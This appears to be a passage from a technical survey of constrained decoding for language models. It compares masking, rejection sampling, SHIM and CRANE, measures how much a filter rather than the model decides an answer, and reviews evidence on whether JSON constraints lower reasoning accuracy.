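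In the binary example, the program always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, because the product rises from 1/16 to 1. It accepts the reverse move only one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one revision, 10% after three and 5.9% after ten, which is 1/17, rounded.

Real rules rarely allow such a calculation, so users don't know how many revisions they need. Parys and colleagues used ten per output, following earlier work. On their molecule task, the samples moved steadily closer to the exact distribution but hadn't reached it after ten revisions.

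### Learning the correction from the parser

All of these methods repeat at least part of their work for every new request. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once per grammar to predict future validity. Their system, SHIM, uses the parser and lexer states that the constrained-decoding engine already has. After `(bv`, for instance, the parser still needs a complete operator, but the lexer has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`.

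The training data comes from 1,000 outputs that the language model generates without a mask. Each token is recorded with its parser state, its lexer state and whether the finished output was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network then learns to predict validity from the token and the two states, which takes at most five minutes. During decoding, the engine multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction and rescales the results. The mask remains in place, so every finished output is still valid, but the method doesn't guarantee how close the probabilities come to the exact ones.

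They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short bit-vector programs, and the table gives averages over the grammars. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact distribution. It is 0 for a perfect match and would be 0.47 for masking in the binary example.

| Method | Divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
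| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| ASAp, stopped at 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |

The logistic regression came closer than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because it avoids choices that force a long ending. On SQL, it improved on masking for three of the only four queries tested, but for the fourth, the only one that joins two tables, it increased the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375.

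SHIM needs a model that already follows the grammar some of the time. If only one output in ten million is valid, 1,000 training samples will almost certainly contain no valid examples. The evaluation has the same limit, because it measures divergence only over valid outputs that the model generated without a mask. SHIM therefore saves time on grammars where rejection sampling would also work, but it does not fix the worst distortions.

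### Does fidelity to the model give better results?

Fidelity is valuable in itself when someone wants many samples that represent the model's range, as in fuzzing, where engineers feed a program varied inputs to find bugs. In the XML test by Parys and colleagues, inputs from masked decoding ran about 7,115 lines of the program, while inputs from CARS ran about 7,985. Inputs from the Markov chain method ran 7,965, even though that method isn't exact.

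If the user wants one correct answer, fidelity helps only as far as the model prefers correct answers. The clearest evidence for fidelity comes from Parys and colleagues, who had Llama-3.1-8B translate 1,034 questions into SQL and counted a query as correct if it returned the right data.

| Method | Correct queries | Generations per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, 10 drafts | 56.7% | 10.00 |
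| Markov chain, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

All four alternatives beat masking by at least four percentage points. The differences between them were within run-to-run variation, so approximate fidelity to the model's preferences seems to have been enough. Ordinary rejection sampling did as well as any other method and needed only about two generations per query, so it is a sensible first choice when the model usually follows the format.

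Park and colleagues had more mixed results with ASAp. It produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on the bit-vector problems, but 73% less often on the string-manipulation problems that both methods could solve. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking produced 363 correct samples and ASAp produced 69. ASAp tended to improve on masking where it had come close to the exact distribution. On the problem where masking did better, neither method was close to that distribution, and masking happened to be biased towards the most probable output.

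The most recent evidence comes from *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), which compared sequential Monte Carlo, using ten drafts, with greedy masked decoding on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Greedy decoding was better at translating English into gloss, a written notation for sign language. It scored 0.339 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236. When the task was finding names in news text, sequential Monte Carlo did better, scoring 0.578 against 0.434 for greedy decoding.

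The weights also included a score for faithfulness to the source text, based on checks such as whether the output covered its main words. The method therefore did not target the exact conditional distribution, so this is not a clean test of fidelity to it. The gloss result does show that ten times the computation can make the answers worse, at least with a model this small.

Tuccio and colleagues propose changing the model instead of correcting its output. For each training input, the model randomly generates three outputs with the mask applied, and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely, without needing correct answers.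 The scores use the model's probabilities without the mask, because rescaling them after masking would hide that a valid output was improbable from the start.

After training, greedy masked decoding improved on all three tasks at all three model sizes, by 9.8 points on average. The 1B model's gloss score rose from 0.342 to 0.570. The 8B model's score for finding names rose from 0.752 to 0.787, but beam search without this training reached 0.857.

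They also trained models on each score separately. When the only reward was the original model's own probability, the 1B model got worse at classifying scientific abstracts, falling from 0.384 to 0.288, while the 8B model reached 0.861 on finding names, the best result in that comparison. So a model's preference among valid outputs can be a good guide to quality on one task and a poor one on another. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The method also requires a new round of training for each new grammar.

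## When does the filter decide the answer instead of the model?

A filtered output depends on which candidates the rule allows and how the model ranks those that remain. The filter decides the answer when the rule removes nearly all the outputs the model ranked highly. The model still decides it if the rule removes only outputs that the model was unlikely to produce anyway.

### Measuring the filter's contribution in bits

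Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by *Z*, the total probability the model assigns to valid outputs. This raises the base-2 logarithm of each valid output's probability by the same amount, −log₂ *Z*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the filtered distribution from the model's own is the average of these increases, so it is also −log₂ *Z* bits. At 0 bits, all of the model's outputs already satisfy the rule. At 1 bit, the filter has removed half of the model's probability, and each further bit halves what remains.

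On this scale, the filter that Challa and colleagues applied to cancer records contributed nothing to GPT-4o's records, all of which passed, and about 2.1 bits to those of ClinicalCamel-70B, of which 22.9% passed. For Qwen3-8B and the balanced brackets of the previous section, where about one attempt in ten million was valid, it comes to about 23 bits. (Masking token by token moves the distribution further than exact conditioning does, by 2 bits instead of 0.9 for the five-digit binary strings.)

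Suppose a model reads the month from a scanned form and gives 0.97 to "17", 0.02 to "11" and 0.01 to "12" (invented numbers). A rule allows only 1 to 12, so *Z* is 0.03 and the filter contributes about 5 bits. Rescaling raises "11" to 0.67 and "12" to 0.33, so the system reports "11" with 67% confidence. That looks like a fairly good reading, although the model gave "11" a probability of only 0.02. The model may have read the form correctly, if the person wrote the day in the month box.

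On a second form, the model gives 0.64 to "11", 0.32 to "12" and 0.04 to "17". The filtered probabilities are again 0.67 and 0.33, but this time the filter contributes only 0.06 bits. Someone who sees only the filtered probabilities can't tell the two forms apart.

If the rule allows only December, the system will return "12" with 100% confidence for any form, including a blank one, regardless of the model's scores.

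We can measure the model's contribution among the survivors in the same way, as the divergence of the filtered distribution from an even split. For both forms it is 0.08 bits, since 0.67 and 0.33 are not far from even. It is zero when there is only one survivor.

When several rules apply, their bits add up. In the invented example of Amelia Rossi's cancellation, *Z* fell to 0.90 after the form rule (0.15 bits), 0.85 after the value rule (0.08 bits) and 0.05 after the fare rule (4.1 bits). The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, but it can affect each rule's share.

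### Conditions under which the filter dominates

The filter largely determines the result if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Few outputs survive.** The model can choose only among what is left, and with one survivor it has no choice.
- **The surviving mass is low.** The model would almost certainly have given a different answer.
- **The model is near chance among the survivors.** Any accuracy above guessing then comes from the rule.
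- **A rule overrides the score.** Some systems check the rules first and ignore the model whenever one of them matches.

The bits measure detects only cases where the model gave little probability to the allowed answers. If the model gives 0.99 to the only allowed answer, the filter contributes about 0.01 bits, even though it would have forced that answer whatever the scores were. The measure also can't detect a model that is near chance at choosing among the allowed answers, which requires comparing its choices with the correct answers.

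### Tests that separate the two contributions

The most obvious test is to compare the model's results with and without the filter. This measures the filter's contribution but leaves the model's unknown.

To measure how much the model contributes to the answer, a developer can keep the filter and replace the model's scores. With random scores, the system picks at random from the answers that pass the filter. With shuffled scores, each input gets the scores the model computed for another input. Shuffling preserves the model's general tendencies, such as a bias toward the most common answer, and removes only the connection between the scores and the input.

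Suppose each question in a test has four options, and a filter always eliminates two wrong ones. The filter doubles the model's accuracy from 26% to 52%, but choosing at random between the remaining two options would score 50%, so the model contributes almost nothing.

Removing one rule at a time shows which rules matter. In the fully filtered run by Challa and colleagues, the check for complete fields rejected 148 records and the vocabulary check rejected another 24, which left nothing for the staging check to reject. They conclude that the field check does most of the filtering.

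This ranking depends partly on the order of the checks. Judging by the pass rates, about 117 records broke the staging rules, so without the field check, the other two checks would still have caught about 141 of the 172 rejected records and let through only about 31. Removing rules one at a time makes overlapping rules look less useful than they are. A developer who deletes two rules that each seemed useless may let through more records than the separate tests suggested.

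Challa and colleagues also tested whether the filter helped with the eventual task. They fine-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on filtered and unfiltered records, then had each version extract cancer stages from 737 real lung-cancer notes. No version did better than always guessing the most common stage. They trained each version only once, so a modest benefit remains possible.

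### Systems in which a rule overrides the score

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns cancers of the womb lining to one of four risk groups. Separate components read the tissue slides, the molecular data and the clinical record, and fill in a fixed set of fields. A program then checks these fields against 12 rules from clinical guidelines, in order of priority. The top rule places any tumour with a mutation in the POLE gene in the low-risk group, even if its cells look aggressive under the microscope.

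When a hard rule matches, its risk group is final and the program sets the confidence to 100%. Otherwise the system uses the guidelines' ordinary risk table, and a language model handles the unclear cases. Hard rules settled 279 of 541 cases.

In a test similar to shuffling the scores, the team inserted contradictory, high-risk tissue findings into all 48 POLE cases, and none of the predictions changed. They also ran the rules and the language models in several combinations. In the table, violations are a share of the patients to whom a hard rule applied.

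| System | Accuracy | Hard-rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules, with logistic regression for unclear cases | 88.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied to its answer | 52.9% | 0% |
| Full system with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.93% |
| Full system with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.93% |
| Full system with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.93% |

Applying the rules to GPT-4o's answers eliminated the violations, but the system was still wrong for almost half the patients. The rules corrected only the cases they covered.

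Changing the language model in the full system did not change the violation rate, but accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 94.3%. The remaining violations were the same for all three models because they came from a wrongly applied exception in the rule code. With Qwen2.5-72B, the system did slightly worse overall than the rules alone, and a hospital that monitored only compliance would not have noticed this.

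In another test, Dai and colleagues stopped the system from retrieving the wider guideline text and left only the executable rules. Accuracy fell to 64.1%, while violations stayed at zero. Accuracy was still perfect in the two groups of patients with a decisive molecular marker, but it was 25.4% in the group without one, about what choosing at random among four risk groups would give.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the rules work, because the reference answers for the marker groups also seem to come from applying the guidelines to each patient. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this circularity for a second, external dataset.

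An override also makes the result depend heavily on the source of the rule's inputs. In an audit of 212 patients with a decisive marker, the system detected the marker in 201. Of the 11 patients it missed, 6 still ended up in the right risk group by another route, but 5 did not.

*Chimera* (Fu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to classify internet traffic inside a network switch. The switch first looks for an exact match with a hard rule. If it finds one, it sets the final score to 1 and ignores the neural score. Otherwise it adds the neural score and a softer rule-based score, each multiplied by a learned weight.

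On a dataset of traffic from household and other connected devices, the neural part alone scored 0.942 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Fixed rules alone scored 0.895, the weighted combination without overrides scored 0.949, and the full design scored 0.950.

The override therefore added 0.001, which could easily be noise. Fu and colleagues argue that it makes the system more robust under attack, but this comparison covers only ordinary accuracy and hardware requirements. An average over all traffic is also a poor test of a rule that matters in only a few cases. A developer needs to compare results with and without the override on the cases where the rule matched.

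### Earlier evidence from planning and geometry

Earlier research on planning compared what a model and a checker each contribute. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 three kinds of problem that a program can check: making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to rearrange blocks.

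When GPT-4 checked its own answers and tried again, its results got worse in almost every domain because it rejected too many correct answers. With a sound external checker that explained each error, the results improved substantially. Resending the same prompt without explanations until the checker accepted an answer kept most, if not all, of that improvement, so the gain came mainly from the checker selecting correct answers.

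Sending the same prompt repeatedly is rejection sampling with a limit on the number of attempts. If 10% of a model's answers are valid, 15 independent attempts include at least one valid answer 79% of the time. If only 0.1% are valid, the chance falls to 1.5%. In these puzzles, every answer that passes the filter is correct, so it doesn't matter which valid answers the model favors, as long as it produces one within the limit.

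A filter therefore can't do much for a model that almost never finds a solution. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports similar results for repairing plans. Detailed feedback from an external checker occasionally helped fix a nearly correct plan, but it did not reliably make up for the model's lack of planning ability. The paper's method instead uses the plans that pass the checker as training data.

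*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends having the model propose plans and an external checker certify them. It also suggests that researchers had overrated self-checking because many of them tested it on tasks for which nobody can write a sound checker, so the model's mistakes in judging its own answers went unnoticed.

In geometry, researchers asked how much symbolic methods could do without a neural model. AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system, combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw with a symbolic engine that derives facts step by step. The engine is more than a filter because it builds the proof itself.

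Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues tried it on the 30 olympiad problems from AlphaGeometry's benchmark.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine, with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
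| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, no language model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

The original comparison had credited Wu's method with only ten problems. In the new result it solved 15, 14 of them within five seconds each on an ordinary laptop. The weak symbolic baseline had made the neural part look more important than it was. The neural part still mattered, because the same symbolic engine solved ten more problems with AlphaGeometry's language model than with GPT-4.

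Later systems have surpassed these results. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the second version solved 84% of all geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024. The first version solved only 54% of that full set, compared with 83% on its own benchmark, whose problems had been adapted to its symbolic language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025 by writing proofs entirely in ordinary language.

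### When dominance is useful and when it hides a failure

Dominance is useful when a rule settles the answer by itself but applies too rarely for a model to learn it well. POLE mutations occurred in about 9% of the patients in the *EndoGov* study. Training that minimises average error puts little weight on such a small group. Three neural models that combined tissue and molecular data reached accuracies of 88.6% to 90.4%, but broke the hard rules for 6.4% to 7.8% of the patients those rules covered.

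An alternative to overriding the neural models is to give them the molecular type directly. When Dai and colleagues did this without retuning, one model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 46.1%. A drop that large is probably due more to the tuning than to the idea, so it isn't strong evidence that only an override can work. But an override is easy to add, and a doctor can check it against the guideline. Using one makes sense if the rule is authoritative and the system can reliably detect when the rule applies.

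A dominant filter is harmful when people treat compliant outputs as evidence that the model works. The month reader will always return a possible month, even if a software update has ruined its ability to read handwriting. Every record that ClinicalCamel-70B contributed to the filtered dataset obeyed the rules, and only the rejection rate showed how badly the model was doing. Developers should therefore keep the model's unfiltered answers and measure accuracy separately for the cases that no hard rule settles.

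### Reporting *Z* and abstaining

A system can also report *Z* with each answer. For a classifier this requires no extra computation, since *Z* is the sum of the allowed scores before rescaling. The month reader would then return "11, 67% among valid months, 3% valid overall", and a person could look at the form. For a gate, the closest equivalent is the share of runs in which it blocks something.

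For generated text, a constrained-decoding engine can estimate *Z* without drawing extra unmasked samples, because it already computes the allowed mass at every step. If it multiplies the allowed masses along each output, the average of these products over many randomly sampled outputs approaches *Z*. In the binary-string example, the product is 1/16 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages to the correct value, 17/32. Neither product is close to that average, so an estimate from a single output can be badly wrong.

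A format rule can make *Z* low even when the answer is likely under the model. In the digit example from the second section, the mask removed most of the probability mainly because it forbade a leading space. It is therefore better to report *Z* separately for format rules and content rules.

A developer can also have the system abstain when *Z* is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. No single threshold in bits suits every task. A reasonable method is to group past cases by *Z*, measure each group's accuracy, and set the threshold where accuracy becomes unacceptable. Rare, decisive rules need an exemption because *Z* is expected to be low when such a rule corrects the model. If the system abstained on every POLE case that looked aggressive, the rule would never take effect in the cases where it matters most.

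Confidence after filtering is a poor substitute for *Z*, as the month example shows. Dai and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing which patients to refer to a doctor, and found that the system's stated probabilities were no use for this because it was overconfident. Referral worked better when it depended on the source of the molecular data. The system determined some patients' tumour types from DNA results and inferred the others less directly from gene activity. When it answered only for the DNA group, it covered 66.9% of patients with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 94.3% accuracy for all patients.

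In a test on the external dataset of 95 patients, the system answered only when a hard rule had settled the case. All 17 answers were correct, though the reference labels came from the same guidelines as the rules. A doctor would have had to decide the other 78 cases.

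## Does constrained decoding make answers better or worse?

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether forcing a language model to follow a format makes its answers less accurate. Many of their comparisons changed several things at once. A developer who wants JSON usually turns on the mask and also changes the prompt, the layout of the reply and how much reasoning the model writes. The evidence now suggests that the mask itself rarely lowers accuracy and that most of the losses come from the other changes.

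### The claim of harm

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares plain-text answers with three kinds of structured output. The strictest is JSON mode, which the paper treats as constrained decoding. The second asks for JSON in the prompt but uses no mask. In the loosest, the model answers in plain text and then converts its answer into the required format.

They tested five models, all now old, on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names. In Shuffled Objects, it works out where objects end up after a series of swaps. They averaged the scores over several wordings of each prompt and used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answers from the replies.

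| Model and task | Plain text | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more damage to reasoning, but they also found a simpler reason for the worst scores. JSON mode doesn't control the order of fields, and on Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason", so the model answered before it had done any reasoning.

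Some of the largest losses occurred without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and about 60% of those replies failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, the model scored 87.0%.

On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. When Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 diseases, its accuracy was 41.6% in plain text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing one. They also tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer service, which enforces a full schema, and most of the loss on reasoning tasks disappeared. With the schema enforced, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, compared with 83.1%.

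### The reply about unequal prompts

The company .txt, which makes the Outlines library, published a reply in November 2024. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific and anyone can check them. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the plain-text prompt for Last Letter described the expected format, while the JSON-mode prompt only told the model to use "the tool", without naming the tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.

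The extracting model also made plain text look easier to use than it was. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of one set of recorded replies, while the extracting model found it in 57%, because the model accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E". Kurt reached 61% with a more flexible pattern and no second model.

He then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with prompts that showed the model the required structure. Accuracy was 77% without the mask and 78% with it on GSM8K, 73% and 77% on Last Letter, and 41% and 44% on Shuffled Objects. These gains are small, and the one on Last Letter is six questions out of 150, which could be chance. But he found no sign of the large losses in the original study.

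A month later, Castillo repeated the tests in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* and got similar results for Llama-3-8B. But GPT-4o-mini still did worse on Shuffled Objects with an enforced schema, scoring 89.8% against 95.1% for plain text with no examples in the prompt, and 65.9% against 92.7% with three. Two looser ways of getting JSON from the same model scored 69.5% and 62.6% with three examples, so strict schema enforcement can't be the whole explanation. All three methods required the model to reason inside JSON.

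*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives more general evidence that asking for a format lowers accuracy more than the distortion from masking does. Open-weight models reasoned and wrote substantially worse when they had to use JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown. Most of the accuracy loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format, before any mask was applied.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

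The effect may also depend on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested five base models and six instruction-tuned models, all open and with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that constraints often help base models and frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on tasks where the model has to write an answer.

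Their results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage of text, all six instruction-tuned models scored lower with JSON constraints, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Two of the five base models improved, with Llama3-8B rising from 42.5% to 59.6%, but the other three lost between 17 and 34 points. The scoring may have favoured free text, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

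Results on other tasks were mixed. When writing biographies under constraints, five of the six instruction-tuned models got a higher share of facts right, but most of them also stated far fewer facts. On multiple-choice questions, the differences were mostly small.

To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo looked at questions that a model answered correctly in free text but not in JSON. The model was typically less confident in the first token of its JSON answer, which they attribute to the mask blocking the natural phrasing it would otherwise have used. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only cases where the constrained answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure the effect on a typical question. They also chose the best prompt separately for each combination of model, task and decoding method, so the main results reflect the prompt and decoding method together rather than the mask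 alone.

### Why the mask can't make a permitted answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, isolate the mask's effect by holding the prompt, the required format and the reasoning text fixed and comparing the probability of the correct final answer with and without the mask. They use the formula from the section on distortion to prove that the mask can't lower this probability if the correct answer obeys the rule. In that case, the mask allows every token of the answer and only divides the answer's probability by the allowed mass at each step, which is at most 1.

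The probability of the correct answer rises if the mask removes a token the model might otherwise have picked at any point along that answer. Otherwise, the probability stays the same.

One of their Last Letter examples uses the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, so the correct answer is "oyaa". The model listed the four letters correctly in its reasoning but then wrote "oya". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each letter is one token and the model assigns probability 1 to each of the first three. For the next token, it assigns 0.60 to the closing quotation mark, 0.35 to "a" and 0.05 to other letters. A rule that requires exactly four letters forbids the quotation mark at this point, which raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.35 to 0.875 (0.35/0.40). It also raises the probability of a wrong four-letter answer from 0.05 to 0.125.

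Nguyen and colleagues call a constraint "sound" if it doesn't exclude the correct answer. In the first section, a sound checker meant one that accepts only valid outputs. Their condition is closer to completeness, but it doesn't require the checker to accept every valid output, as long as it accepts the correct answer.

The proof is about random sampling, but a similar argument works for greedy decoding. If the greedy answer without a mask is already valid, each of its tokens is allowed and is the most probable choice, so the mask doesn't change the answer.

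This result is consistent with the finding that masking distorts a model's preferences, because every valid answer keeps or gains probability, but some gain much more than others. In the earlier booking-form example, masking left Chicago at 29% but raised Newcastle from 1% to 71%. If the customer wanted Chicago, masking kept the chance of a correct booking at 29%, while rejection sampling would have raised it to about 97%. The theorem compares masking only with unmasked generation, where an invalid answer counts as wrong, so a better filter may exist.

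### Tests on eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory with eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved problems, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder eight-name version of Last Letter, and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

They used three arrangements. In the first, the whole reply was JSON, with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. In the second, the model reasoned in plain text and a second call put the answer into the required format. In the third, taken from the earlier paper *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote freely until it produced a trigger token, which turned on the mask. Here the trigger was the token that would normally end the reply.

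They also separated two kinds of rule. A format rule requires a JSON object but allows any text as the answer. A validity rule also limits the answer to what the question allows, such as four letters for Last Letter or a whole number from 0 to 999 for AIME. The table shows accuracy on Last Letter for five of the models. In the first three columns of results, the models reason freely and then give a JSON answer.

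| Model | No mask | Format rule | Format and validity rules | Both rules, reasoning inside JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 93.3% |

The format rule made little difference to most of these models because they already followed the format. The validity rule helped more, and Llama3-8B gained the most, at 17.4 percentage points. On GSM8K, the two rules together raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points for eight of the nine models tested. The ninth, Qwen3.5-2B, gained 28 points because over a third of its unmasked replies failed to parse.

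The second arrangement is the cleanest test of the theorem because the same reasoning text can go through the extraction step with and without a mask. On Last Letter with plain-text answers, the mask improved accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six models tested. With JSON answers, the gains were 1 to 3 points.

A more lenient grader would probably shrink some of these gains. Several validity gains came from removing the spaces in answers like "H E N E" or changing "28.00" to "28", which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. But such code couldn't restore the missing letter in "oya". The model has to choose that letter, using its own reasoning as a guide.

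### Where the theorem stops

The theorem keeps the reasoning text fixed, so it doesn't cover a mask that applies while the model is reasoning. Such a mask could exclude every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer, or only those that lead to wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that in the usual case, where it excludes some of each, the mask could make answers better or worse.

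The last column of the table shows how large the effect can be. Llama3-8B scored 71.0% with free reasoning and 2.0% with its reasoning inside JSON, under the same rules for the answer. Newer and larger models lost much less, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the mask itself seems to have cut the reasoning short. Given the JSON prompt but no mask, the model wrote an average of 192 tokens per Last Letter question and scored 0%. It often explained the solution before giving the JSON, and the grader rejected those answers. With the mask, it had to start with JSON, wrote an average of only 73 tokens and scored 9.8%. When it reasoned freely before giving a masked answer, it scored 65.2%. The mask therefore raised the official score from 0% to 9.8%, but it might well have lowered the score if the grader had accepted JSON at the end.

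They also tried to improve the reasoning by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". This raised the AIME score of Qwen3.5-27B from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 62.2% to 55.6%. They ran all of these tests with the models' built-in thinking mode off, so the results don't show how masks affect a model that reasons at length before its visible reply.

The theorem also fails if the mask excludes the correct answer. The proof treats the correct answer as one exact sequence of tokens, so a mask can exclude it just by forbidding its spelling. In the digit example from the second section, forbidding a leading space lowered the total probability of the answer 3 from 0.85 to 0.71. If either spelling is acceptable, the mask did harm.

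Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of marker lines that label it as code. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure because the prompt didn't ask for it. They note that anyone who accepts fenced JSON must also allow it in the schema, or the theorem no longer applies. Incomplete checkers for program code can similarly exclude correct programs.

When a prompt doesn't match the format a mask enforces, the mask can exclude almost all the answers a model would naturally give. Schall and de Melo applied a JSON mask while using a SQuAD prompt written for plain text. The Mistral-7B base model scored 4.6%, compared with 64.7% for plain text and 71.5% with a prompt written for JSON. Most of the instruction-tuned models did much better.

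In a smaller test, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed them to output only synonyms such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". The models kept most of their accuracy, scoring 6 to 9 points lower than when they could use the words in the prompt.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model finishes its answer. Nguyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 600 tokens on most tasks. When Qwen3.5-2B reasoned inside JSON with the format mask on, only 88.4% of its replies to GSM8K problems could be parsed. Presumably, most of the others reached the token limit before the closing brace.

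### Why models need room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a mask that leaves no room for reasoning limits what a model can compute. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each token. If the rule allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to work out the answer in a single pass.

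They prove that when the set of valid outputs is finite, a constant-depth circuit of threshold gates can compute the masked model's answer. Each gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, and the circuit can grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper. Complexity theorists widely believe that such circuits can't solve certain problems, such as determining whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer that question correctly for networks of every size when the mask allows only "yes" or "no".

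Free reasoning removes this limit because each new token gives the model another pass, in which it can read its earlier steps. For any program whose number of steps is polynomial in the input length, some model can simulate it by writing one step per token. Banerjee and colleagues show that a grammar can preserve this ability if it allows a reasoning section before the answer.

The proof shows only that a suitable model exists, not that a trained model will reason well. It also covers only finite sets of outputs. A JSON schema with a free-text reasoning field allows unlimited outputs, so the limit on computation doesn't apply there and can't explain the losses inside JSON. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, because they compare answers that follow the same reasoning, while Banerjee and colleagues consider masks that prevent that reasoning.

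The CRANE algorithm turns the mask on and off during a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as `<<`. The mask then enforces the grammar until the model produces the closing marker, `>>`. The prompt tells the model to use these markers, which can appear several times if the reasoning includes intermediate formulas.

The CRANE paper tests its method on GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with variable names and asks for a formula. In one problem about hiring a vehicle, the model wrote a valid but incorrect formula when it had to answer at once. With free reasoning it came close to the right formula but made a syntax error, and with CRANE it got the formula right. The table gives accuracy for four of the nine models.

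| Model | Immediate answer, no mask | Immediate answer, masked | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When the models answered without reasoning first, the mask changed accuracy by at most two points for eight of the nine models and by five for Llama-3.1-8B. CRANE beat the other methods on all nine. These results fit the view that masks do little harm by themselves and that accuracy falls mainly because the models skip the reasoning.

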